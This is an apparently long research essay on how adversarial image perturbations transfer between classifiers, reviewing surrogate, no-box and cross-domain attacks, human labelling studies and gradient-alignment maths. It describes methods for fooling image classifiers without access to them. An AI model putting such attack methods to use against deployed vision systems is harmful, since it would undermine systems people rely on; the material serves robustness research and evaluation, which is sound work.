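Carlini and Wagner took away the shared training images. They were testing methods for detecting adversarial examples and needed a baseline for an attacker without access to the defended network. They split a training set in half, trained one network on each half, attacked the first and tried the results on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 change of 5.1. The dataset was evidently MNIST, as the white-box attacks in the same experiment needed a mean change of 2.05, whereas the undefended CIFAR-10 network in their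 next experiment needed only 0.17. (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

This is far above the 2013 figures, probably because the attack was stronger. Carlini and Wagner could set how far the chosen wrong class's score had to exceed all the others on the surrogate, and a larger margin requires a larger change to the input. In a related test on MNIST, examples that only just crossed the boundary transferred between two detectors 84% of the time. Pushing them further raised the transfer rate to 98% and increased the mean change by 28%.

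The size of the change weakens the 98% result. The mean change is nearly twice the distance between the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found, so the norm alone cannot guarantee that these images kept their class. Carlini and Wagner also give no figure for random noise of the same length with this result. The result is good evidence that disjoint data does not prevent transfer, particularly alongside the 2013 experiments, which did include noise. But it does not show what share of the errors came from the first network.

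Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same amount of data. They varied the share of images that the two networks had in common, from none to all, and the number of classes they had in common. They measured an attack's success by how much the target classifier's accuracy fell on test images from the shared classes. The table gives the correlation between this drop and each kind of overlap.

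| Dataset | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the networks shared no training images than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this, and their results varied more from run to run when the networks shared few classes. They got a more regular pattern when they hid a random selection of the surrogate's classes at each step and averaged over 100 selections, so that the attack could not rely on a wrong class that the target classifier might lack. With this method, success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose with the proportion of shared images, and the number of shared classes made little difference.

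The attacks could change each value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255. Noise of that size would probably cause many errors even without a surrogate, and the fall in accuracy includes those errors. The correlations are still informative because the noise would be the same at every degree of overlap, but the absolute success rates may overstate how many errors the networks share.

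### A different kind of classifier

Most image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn directly which label goes with which image. A generative classifier learns how probable an image would be if it belonged to each class, then applies Bayes' rule to find the most probable class. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built several of each kind and tested them on MNIST and on telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. Adversarial examples transferred relatively well from one generative classifier to another, but not between generative and discriminative classifiers in either direction.

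They also tried to give the attacker a better surrogate by training ordinary convolutional networks to imitate the generative classifiers. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a white-box attack reduced the accuracy of the four main generative classifiers to between 5.5% and 30.8%. Attacks made on surrogates trained on the target classifier's output probabilities left accuracy between 48.7% and 53.3%, and those made on surrogates trained only on its labels left it between 56.4% and 68.5%. The same attacks fooled the surrogates themselves almost every time once the per-pixel limit reached 0.2.

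These surrogates were trained on the target classifier's answers, so their training was not separate from the target's. Many of the target's adversarial errors still did not occur in the surrogates. Two models can therefore be closely connected through training and still differ substantially in which adversarial examples they misclassify.

Weak transfer to the generative classifiers could just mean that they are hard to fool, since they were also hard to fool by direct attack. Weak transfer in the other direction is better evidence that the two kinds of model make different errors, because the discriminative classifiers were easier to fool directly. The surrogate results are reported alongside white-box attacks but without a noise control. Some of the drop from the generative classifiers' clean accuracy of over 98% may therefore be due to the size of the perturbation, in which case the two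 kinds of model share even fewer errors than the figures suggest.

A generative classifier looks like a promising class check for an attacker whose target classifier is discriminative, but accuracy is a problem. Two of the generative classifiers that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested scored below 50% on the full ten-class CIFAR-10, so they used only the aeroplane and frog classes. They reached about 90% by feeding their models features from a pretrained discriminative network. A checker built this way would be more accurate, but it may inherit some of that network's errors.

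### No labels in common

An attacker can make an image look like a snake to one model by using a surrogate that has never learned the class "snake", as Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*. They merged classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 30 broader ones, and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the target classifiers. The attacker first runs the target classifier on ordinary images from the surrogates' classes and records the labels. If it often labels lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake", and the attacker uses the surrogates to make an image more like a lizard.

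The choice of attack greatly affected the results. One method raised the surrogates' final score for the stand-in class. The other made the image's features in the surrogates' intermediate layers resemble those of the stand-in class. The results below are for some of the pairs, with changes of up to 16/255, averaged over six target classifiers.

| Chosen wrong class | Stand-in class | Any error, final-score method | Any error, feature method | Chosen wrong class, feature method |
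|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 31.6% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Spider | 24.5% | 45.9% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2% | 59.9% | 2.1% |

Inkawhich and colleagues report no noise control. One would probably have been useful, because the error rate in the final-score column stays between about 24% and 32% whatever the stand-in class, as we would expect if much of the error came from the size of the change.

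The targeted results include a partial control. The two rows for "large vehicle" use the same method, size limit and chosen wrong class, but targeted success falls from 65.3% with a small vehicle as the stand-in to 2.1% with a boat. General damage to the image cannot explain that difference, so the surrogates must have supplied something specific that the target classifiers also respond to.

The models still had much in common. Both sets of classes came from ImageNet, and in this test both included dogs, cats and vehicles. When the classes were divided so that they overlapped less obviously, the best targeted success rate fell to 44.8%. The attacker also used the target classifier's outputs to choose the stand-in. In a third test, the surrogates came from ImageNet and the target classifiers from Places365, a dataset of scenes. The feature method caused errors on 75.6% to 94.8% of images,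 and for classes without a direct counterpart its targeted success rate was as high as 59.5%.

### A surrogate that has seen twenty images

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020), the attacker cannot query the target classifier and has at most 20 images from two classes, including the one to be altered, on which to train a surrogate. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images mostly memorises them, so Li, Guo and Chen used an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then produces an image from the code. For each class, they picked one training image as a prototype and trained the network to output it for every image of that class. The attack then alters an image so that the network's output moves away from the prototype of the image's class and towards that of the other class.

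The experiment tested eight standard classifiers on altered versions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.1. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Training images | Average accuracy of the target classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Plain auto-encoder, which reproduces its input | 20 | 57.8% |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% |
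| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

The best auto-encoder apparently beat a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on the same 1.2 million images as the target classifiers. The comparison probably overstates the auto-encoder's advantage, since its attack finished with 100 steps of a method designed to improve transfer, while the ResNet-50 attack seems to have used only basic gradient steps. The result is still remarkable because these auto-encoders were poor classifiers, labeling only 73% of new images correctly when choosing between two classes. A surrogate evidently does not have to be good at the target classifier's task to find changes that cause the target to make errors.

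The comparison does not include accuracy under random noise. The attack through the ordinary classifier is a rough substitute, because it had the same limit and left accuracy at 81.3%, so not every change of up to 0.1 does great damage. The attack through the plain auto-encoder is harder to interpret, because it lowered accuracy to 57.8% even though the auto-encoder had learned nothing about classes. It may have exploited weaknesses that the target classifiers share, or it may have blurred or distorted the photographs in ways that would reduce any classifier's accuracy. Testing random noise would not show which, because noise lacks the smooth structure that such a pattern may have. A better control would add the patterns computed for some photographs to unrelated ones.

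### A generator guided by chest X-rays

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, did include noise, and it changes how their results look. They trained a generator network to alter any image so that a fixed guide classifier becomes less confident in its original answer. They trained it on paintings, comics or chest X-rays, then applied it to ImageNet photographs. The abstract reports success rates of up to about 99%.

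That figure comes from guides trained on ImageNet. The guide and the target classifiers were trained on the same task with the same photographs, and only the generator's training images came from another domain. In a stricter test, Naseer and colleagues used CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, as the guide. The table shows how often an ImageNet classifier changed its label.

| Limit | Target classifier | Gaussian noise | Generator trained on X-rays | Generator trained on comics |
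|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | VGG-19 | 23.6% | 40.8% | 48.5% |
| 10/255 | ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 33.7% |
| 10/255 | DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| 32/255 | VGG-19 | 61.1% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 32/255 | ResNet-50 | 47.2% | 62.2% | 71.9% |
| 32/255 | DenseNet-121 | 39.9% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

When both the guide and the generator were trained on X-rays and the limit was 10/255, the attack beat noise by only about 4 points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, though by 17 points on VGG-19. At 32/255 the success rates are much higher, but noise alone changes between 40% and 61% of the labels. Even the small margins may overstate the attack's advantage, because the limit caps only the largest change to any value. Gaussian noise within that limit can be weaker on average than a generator's pattern that changes almost every value by the full amount allowed.

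The comics generator had the same X-ray guide and did better in five of the six rows, beating noise by 14 to 25 points at the smaller limit. Something learned from X-rays therefore carries over to photographs, at least when the generator was trained on pictures with more varied colours and shapes. But CheXNet may not have been wholly independent of ImageNet. Medical networks often start from weights learned on ImageNet, and if this one did, the guide and its targets were both trained on ImageNet.

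## What it means for an image to lie well inside its class

An attacker who uses a class check wants each image to stay in its source class, preferably far from the point where people would start to disagree about its label. For the digit 3, the true class contains every image that people would label a 3. This region can differ from the regions where the auxiliary classifier $h$ and the target classifier $f$ output "3". The attacker needs an image that is inside the true class but outside the region of $f$. The region of $h$ matters only as a substitute for the true class.

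### Measuring depth

The simplest measure of depth in the true class is the share of people who give the image that label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define another, the size of the smallest change that would turn the image into a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : o(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

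Here $o$ is the label people would give, $y$ is the source class, and $\bot$ stands for images that show nothing recognisable. Turning a 3 into a 5 therefore counts, but smudging it until nobody can read it doesn't. The two measures can disagree, because everyone may recognise a neatly written 3 that is only 20 pixels away from an equally neat 5.

How deep an image lies inside its class can mean its distance to the nearest decision boundary, called the margin, or how stable its label is under random noise. These two measures give very different results, as Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. They measured how much a network's output changed when they added random noise to photographs, and counted the gradient steps needed to reach another label. Random noise changed the output little for natural photographs, but a few gradient steps moved them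 into a randomly chosen wrong class. A natural image is therefore far from the boundary in most directions but very close to it in a few.

Ordinary adversarial images were also close to a boundary, but noise changed the network's output on them much more. When the attack also optimised for stability under noise, the images moved far into the wrong region and needed many more steps to leave it. An image can therefore be deep inside the target classifier's region for "5" while people still see a 3.

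### Why a high confidence is not a distance

It is tempting to read a softmax output of 99.9% as a sign that an image is far from any boundary. With two classes, the confidence in the source class depends only on the margin $m$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 raises a margin of 1 to 10 and the confidence from 73% to 99.995%. No image changes label, so the boundary and every image's distance from it stay the same.

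The distance also depends on how fast the margin falls as the image changes. To first order, the L2 distance to the boundary is

$$d \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|}.$$

An image with a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 20 is about 0.5 from the boundary. An image with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1 is about 2 from it, four times as far, although the network's confidence is only 88%.

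Confidence gives some indication of how far an image lies inside its class. In their study of ImageNet source images, Ozbulak and colleagues compared networks' doubt about a clean image (1 minus the highest confidence) with the size of the smallest change that led to an error on another model. Across three attacks and two norms, the correlations were between −0.54 and −0.63, so doubt accounted for roughly 30% to 40% of the variation. A class check that requires 99% confidence from $h$ will tend to select images deeper inside the region of $h$, but it cannot guarantee any particular distance from the boundary. It guarantees even less about distance from the true class's boundary, which may lie elsewhere.

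### One handwritten 3

Suppose an attacker starts from a handwritten 3 and wants $f$ to output "5". If we ignore labels other than 3 and 5, the finished image can land in one of eight positions.

| People see | $h$ outputs | $f$ outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | The attack succeeds and the check keeps the image |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | The attack succeeds, but the check discards the image because $h$ shares the error |
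| 5 | 5 | 5 | The digit has changed, $f$ is right, and the check discards the image |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | The digit has changed, $f$ is right, but the check keeps the image |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | The attack has failed |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | The attack has fooled only $h$ |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | The digit has changed, and neither classifier has responded |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | The digit has changed, and only $h$ has responded |

The first row shows the outcome the attacker wants. The image in that row may be deep in its true class, with every person calling it a 3, or it may be a scrawl that three people in five call a 3, since a majority vote labels both as a 3.

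In the fourth row, someone has turned the 3 into a 5 and $h$ still outputs "3". Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example against $h$, because the classifier's label stays the same when it should change. Formally, it is a changed image $x^*$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly labelled image $x$ for which

$$h(x^*) = h(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x), \qquad o(x^*) \neq \bot.$$

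Adversarial examples are usually sensitivity-based, meaning that the label changes when it should not. Research on invariance errors, where the label stays the same when it should change, has mostly concerned the classifier under attack, but for a class check the invariance of $h$ matters more. Every image that drifts out of its class and still passes the check is an invariance error of $h$, except that it may exceed the usual limit on perturbation size.

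### When the digit changes and the label does not

Tramèr and colleagues produced such images without using any classifier. To alter an MNIST digit, they slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and changed the original to resemble it, keeping the change within a size limit. One of the researchers also made some by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

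| Limit on the change | Method | People agreed on a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, by any amount (26 on average when successful) | Algorithm | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Algorithm | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Algorithm | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | By hand | 88% |

These limits are well below the 0.76 that Goodfellow measured between the nearest pair of different MNIST digits. But an image can change class before it reaches its neighbour. The image halfway between that pair is 0.38 from each, and people cannot give it both labels, so at least one of the two digits must change class within a distance of 0.38.

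Several transfer experiments on MNIST have used a limit of 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues' results show that this does not guarantee that an image keeps its class. Their results don't imply that a fifth of the images in those experiments changed class, because Tramèr and colleagues were trying to change the digit, while an ordinary attack follows a network's gradient without trying to do so.

Classifiers trained against larger changes were more likely to miss that an image had become a different digit. When changes of up to 0.3 per pixel led people to give an image a new label, an undefended network agreed with that label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. Another classifier was proven to keep its label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is correct, but some of the changes it covers turn one digit into another.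 On the algorithm's 100 images at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with them on 12%.

This makes it hard to choose a class check. An ordinarily trained checker is easy to fool, so a search that uses its gradient may attack the checker itself. An adversarially trained checker resists this better, but it is also less sensitive to real changes in the digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple choice of distance removes the problem in general. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the classification task, since one could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

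### What people see in slightly altered images

The best evidence of how far an ordinary adversarial example lies inside its class comes from asking people to label it. In an early test, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online workers looked at original and altered MNIST digits. The great majority of the altered digits remained recognisable.

People can notice a change to an image and still see the same class, as with a photograph of a dog that has visible speckles. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered when the limit on the change was 8/255. This result is not evidence against the images lying well inside their classes.

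*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides more serious evidence. It reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 74% accuracy, a record at the time, under a strong set of attacks limited to 8/255. In a small human study of the images that fooled the classifier, some no longer showed their original class. From this, the paper estimates that people would score only about 90% on a full set of attacked test images. Since only about 26% of the images fooled the classifier, those that no longer show their original class must make up roughly a third of the apparent successes.

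The result depends on which network the attacker uses. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, and they cite earlier work in which images made on such networks fooled people more easily. Similarly, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks within 8/255 on another robust classifier, on CIFAR-100, "not infrequently" altered what people perceive, but it gives no counts from human labellers. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change competes with less detail. Neither result implies that a third of the images that fool an ordinary network on large photographs have changed class.

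### Fragile photographs and neighbouring classes

Even if people still give the images that transfer their original labels, those images might have been poor examples of their classes to begin with. Ozbulak and colleagues call a photograph "fragile" if noise or a shift in contrast can change the label a classifier gives it. About half of their photographs were fragile, and adversarial examples made from these transferred far more often than the rest. Seven models give 42 ordered pairs between which an image can transfer. Adversarial examples made from 1,743 of the photographs transferred in more than 25 of these pairs on average, while those made from 585 did so in fewer than five. Those that transferred more often also tended to need smaller changes.

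These results concern depth in the classifiers' regions. A photograph counted as "fragile" if any one of the seven models got it wrong, and the seven included AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which are much weaker than the others. The noise could change a value by up to 38/255, about 15% of the range. A fragile photograph can therefore still be obvious to people. But the finding does show that transfer rates give extra weight to images that were already near some model's boundary, so a high rate is weak evidence that an attack can push out images that lie deep inside the target classifier's region.

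In a second study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong labels that the same seven models gave to 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the target classifier's five most likely labels for the clean photograph. Many errors also stayed within a family of related classes, far more than if the wrong labels were random.

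| Source image shows | Related classes among the 1,000 | Errors within the family | Expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or other canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cat or other feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Whether an image is well inside its class depends on how narrow the classes are. If a classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another, the image may be near the true boundary between the breeds but still deep inside the class "dog". Most people could not name the breed either. An attacker who wants a stop sign to pass for a speed-limit sign gains little from a classifier that confuses near-identical classes.

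The design of the experiment probably exaggerates this pattern. The attacks aimed at random wrong classes, but the program tested the other models after every step and kept the version with the smallest change that fooled them. Such an image has only just crossed a class boundary, and the first boundary it crosses will often lead to a similar class. Attacks that continue past that point could make the models choose less similar classes.

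### Curves whose true label a program can compute

Nobody knows exactly where the true boundary between classes of photographs lies. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by inventing a task in which the classifier must decide whether a curve in an image crosses itself. One program draws the curve from a list of numbers, its latent code, and another computes the true label from the curve's coordinates. The researchers could therefore change the code and recompute the true label. They estimated how deep an image lies inside its class by searching for the smallest change to its code that changed the true label.

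A network trained on 66 million curves labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. One attack changed a curve's latent code, so the result was always a properly drawn curve. At its most effective size, this attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. A second attack changed the pixels directly, by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, and reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

The two attacks caused errors at different depths, meaning distances from the true boundary. About 6% of typical curves were within 0.01875 of the boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 53% of the curves that the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the latent-code attack were closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary errors, and many looked ambiguous to people. The pixel attack worked on almost any curve, however obvious, and the curves it affected had depths similar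 to those of typical curves.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that images with small pixel changes lie well inside their class, but counts against the same claim for images drawn from a latent code. However, an image with altered pixels has no latent code of its own, so the measured depth must be that of the original curve. The claim that the altered image is equally deep depends on the change being small.

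The generative attack of Song and colleagues is closer to the latent-code attack because it also searches over codes. The curve result suggests that many of the generative attack's successes should be borderline images. All five workers who labeled the images agreed on only about half of them, which fits this prediction, but badly drawn digits would produce the same disagreement. Unlike the curve program, a GAN can draw images that resemble nothing in the training data, so it may find errors farther from the true boundary.

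Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on curves with random noise added to the pixels. It was 92.84% accurate under the same pixel attack, and most of its errors were on curves close to the true boundary. This fits the human labels collected by Dunn et al. and Bartoldson et al., and it suggests that a class check is most useful against a robust target classifier.

### Do the same changes influence people?

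In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether, for people, changes computed on neural networks leave an image less deep inside its true class than random noise of the same strength does. They computed the changes on ten networks at once, with an extra layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye, and changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by distracting patterns, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog".

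As a control, the researchers turned the computed change upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping keeps the change's strength and texture but stops it from lining up with the image. On two networks not used to make the images, the flipped change altered fewer than 1.5% of labels, while the correctly oriented change fooled the networks 57% to 89% of the time. Most people were also less accurate with the correctly oriented change than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

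In another condition, both answer options were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the class the image had been altered towards more than half the time in all three groups, which loss of image quality alone would not explain.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect size for what appears to be the same experiment, as the numbers of participants match. The correctly oriented change raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). When the cat-and-dog test was repeated without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. Elsayed and colleagues had concluded from informal checks that people with enough time are not fooled, which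 is nearly right even for such large changes. Some of the remaining difference may be due to the change covering up important details.

Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, used changes of only 2 to 16 steps out of 255 and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most informative experiment, one version of a photograph of an omelette, for example, had been altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different wrong class. Participants were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like the other class, so a preference for the clearer picture could not explain their answers.

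On average, people's choices agreed with the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of just 2 steps, they agreed on 52% of trials. A neural network that had not helped to make the images agreed on 85.3%. People therefore provide an unusually, though not perfectly, independent check on an image's class.

These figures describe a direction of influence and are weak evidence of whether an image has left its class. A person can judge which of two omelettes looks slightly more cat-like and still see both as omelettes. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this separately by asking people to label single images, and people made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps. This result is more relevant to how deep an image lies in its true class.

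Other experiments tested whether people can guess a network's wrong answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably agreed with networks on many kinds of image, including handwritten digits and patterns resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found the agreement weak, and close to chance once the choice of images and answers was controlled. Neither result establishes how deep inside a class the images lie, because a person can pick the machine's answer from a short list while seeing something quite different in the image.

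### A test of "well inside"

Evidence supports the claim that most images stay inside their true class after small pixel changes made using ordinarily trained networks, provided that the originals were clear and the classes are not too similar. The evidence is weaker for images that fool robust classifiers and for images found by searching over latent codes. The usual majority votes can't establish the stronger claim that an image lies well inside its class. If only 60% of people would call an image a 3, a majority of five randomly chosen workers will still do so 68% of the time. If 80% would, the majority will do so 94% of the time, and all five will agree in about a third of cases.

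A better test would show each image to several dozen people and report the distribution of agreement. The answers should allow for doubt, which a forced choice of class would hide. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) offers a suitable question with four answers: the image shows the stated class, it shows something else, it is unclear, or it shows nothing meaningful. Different people should label the clean original and a copy with the same change flipped, to separate the effect of the attack from that of a poor photograph or general damage. Generated images have no original, so their controls would be images from the same generator that the target classifier labels correctly.

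Researchers could then measure how far an image is from the edge of its class by altering it further, in steps, towards the chosen wrong class until most people stop giving it the source label. If adversarial images needed about as much further change as their controls, they would be well inside their class in a sense that agreement alone does not capture. Researchers could also use the same labels to measure how often $h$ passes images that have left their class, and to test whether $h$'s confidence predicts human agreement among the images that fool $f$.

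## How a surrogate with nearly orthogonal gradients can still help

A surrogate can help an attacker even when its gradient is almost at right angles to the target classifier's gradient. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in a space with that many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The surrogate's usefulness therefore depends on how far its gradient departs from 90 degrees compared with a direction picked at random.

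### The effect of one small step

If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the target classifier's margin becomes approximately

$$m_f(x+\delta) \approx m_f(x) + \nabla_x m_f(x) \cdot \delta.$$

An attacker who has only the surrogate $g$ takes a step of L2 length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin of $g$ fastest, so $\delta = -\epsilon\,\nabla_x m_g / \|\nabla_x m_g\|$. Substituting this gives

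$$\text{fall in the margin of } f \approx \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x m_f\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two margin gradients. With two classes, the loss gradient points exactly opposite to the margin gradient, so $\cos\theta$ is the gradient alignment. With more classes, the two cosines are close when one wrong class is the main rival.

The image fools $f$ once the fall exceeds the original margin, which requires a step of length

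$$\epsilon \approx \frac{m_f(x)}{\|\nabla_x m_f\| \cos\theta}.$$

For a random direction, the cosine typically has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, because the squares of a direction's cosines with $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and so average $1/n$. For the photograph, $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ is about 0.0026. A random direction is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it.

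Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target classifier has a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 5, and that the surrogate's gradient has an alignment of 0.05 with the target's, an angle of about 87 degrees.

| Direction of the step | Alignment | Length needed | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target classifier's own gradient | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3/255 |
| Surrogate's gradient | 0.05 | 8 | 5/255 |
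| Random, with the favourable sign | 0.0026 | 155 | 102/255 |

To fool the target classifier, a change along the surrogate's gradient must be 20 times as long as one along the target's own gradient. A change in a random direction must be about 19 times as long as the one along the surrogate's gradient. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total length of about 12, which is more than enough along the surrogate's gradient but far too short in a random direction.

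A step along the surrogate's gradient changes some values much more than others, so an attacker with a limit of 8/255 per value would use only the signs of the gradient. If the entries of both gradients are roughly normally distributed, this reduces the alignment by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04. The margin then falls by about 12 × 5 × 0.04 = 2.4, which is still enough. Random changes of plus or minus 8/255 would typically move the margin by only 0.16, in either direction.

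### Five ImageNet networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The average for each pair was between 0.01 and 0.04, and they described the gradients as orthogonal.

At the networks' usual input size, however, these cosines are about 4 to 16 times the typical size for random directions. They are also averages over many images, and for random directions the positive and negative cosines would largely cancel out. The gradients therefore have a small but real tendency to point the same way.

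Errors transferred readily between the same networks when the changes to the images were large. Liu and colleagues attacked 100 photographs that all five networks had labelled correctly. The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change | Size | Accuracy of the network attacked | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated attack, very small steps | 1.2–1.6 | 0% | 84–100% |
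| One step along the gradient | about 23.5 | 1–5% | 7–25% |
| Iterated attack, larger steps | 22.5–23.8 | 0% | 5–39% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | not applicable | 67–86% |

The single-step results fit the formula well. Noise of the same size caused errors on 14% to 33% of the photographs, while a step along another network's gradient caused errors on 75% to 93%. These changes were large, about three times as long as a change of 8/255 in every value. With the margin and gradient length from the invented example, a step with an alignment of 0.02 would need a length of 20 to cause an error, and these steps had a length of about 36.

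Very small changes also fit this explanation. A change just big enough to fool one network is far too small to fool the others, so it seldom transfers.

### The same networks as class checks

These results also matter for the class check, because they show that two classifiers' errors can be nearly independent under small changes but heavily shared under large ones. Suppose an attacker has full access to one of the five networks and uses another to check that the altered photographs still show their source class. With the very small changes, the checker would pass between 84% and 100% of the photographs. After a single gradient step of size 23.5, it would pass only 7% to 25%, although the photographs it rejected would presumably still show their source class.

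In the invented example, a white-box step of 0.4 along the gradient of $f$ would lower the margin of a similar checker by only 0.4 × 5 × 0.05 = 0.1. A short attack on $f$ therefore hardly affects a checker with nearly orthogonal gradients. But checking adds little when the attack is short, because a very small change to a photograph almost never alters what it shows. Larger changes and newly generated images need checking more, and for them the low alignment measured at the original image offers much less protection against shared errors.

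### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The formula approximates the margin as linear in $\delta$. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives, describes how fast the gradient changes. If the curvature is at most $\sigma$ in every direction at each point along the perturbation, the estimate is off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\epsilon^2$.

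If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the estimate's error is at most 0.008 for the white-box step of 0.4. For the surrogate's step of 8, the error could be as large as 3.2, more than the predicted fall of 2. Weak alignment forces the attacker to take long steps, for which the estimate is least reliable.

Liu and colleagues saw strong curvature when they plotted the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction orthogonal to it. All five networks misclassified the image after a smaller change along the gradient than along the random direction. But this also happened when the image was moved backwards along the gradient, which should have made VGG-16 more confident in the correct label.

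The second-order term could explain this, because reversing $\delta$ reverses the sign of $\nabla m \cdot \delta$ but leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ unchanged. If so, the surrogate helps at long range partly by finding a direction to which other networks are sensitive, whichever way the image moves along it. The plots cover only one photograph, so they cannot show how common this is.

A longer step isn't always better, either. Liu and colleagues moved another image steadily along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 classified it correctly. ResNet-152's label switched between right and wrong several times before staying wrong.

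### Attacks that fit the surrogate too closely

An iterated attack recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every step, so it can follow the curves in the surrogate's loss. This helps against the surrogate but may not help against another model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 100 steps fooled the surrogate on every photograph, while a single step that changed the photographs by a similar amount failed on 1% to 5% of them. But the other networks classified slightly more photographs correctly after 100 steps, about 20% on average compared with 18% after one.

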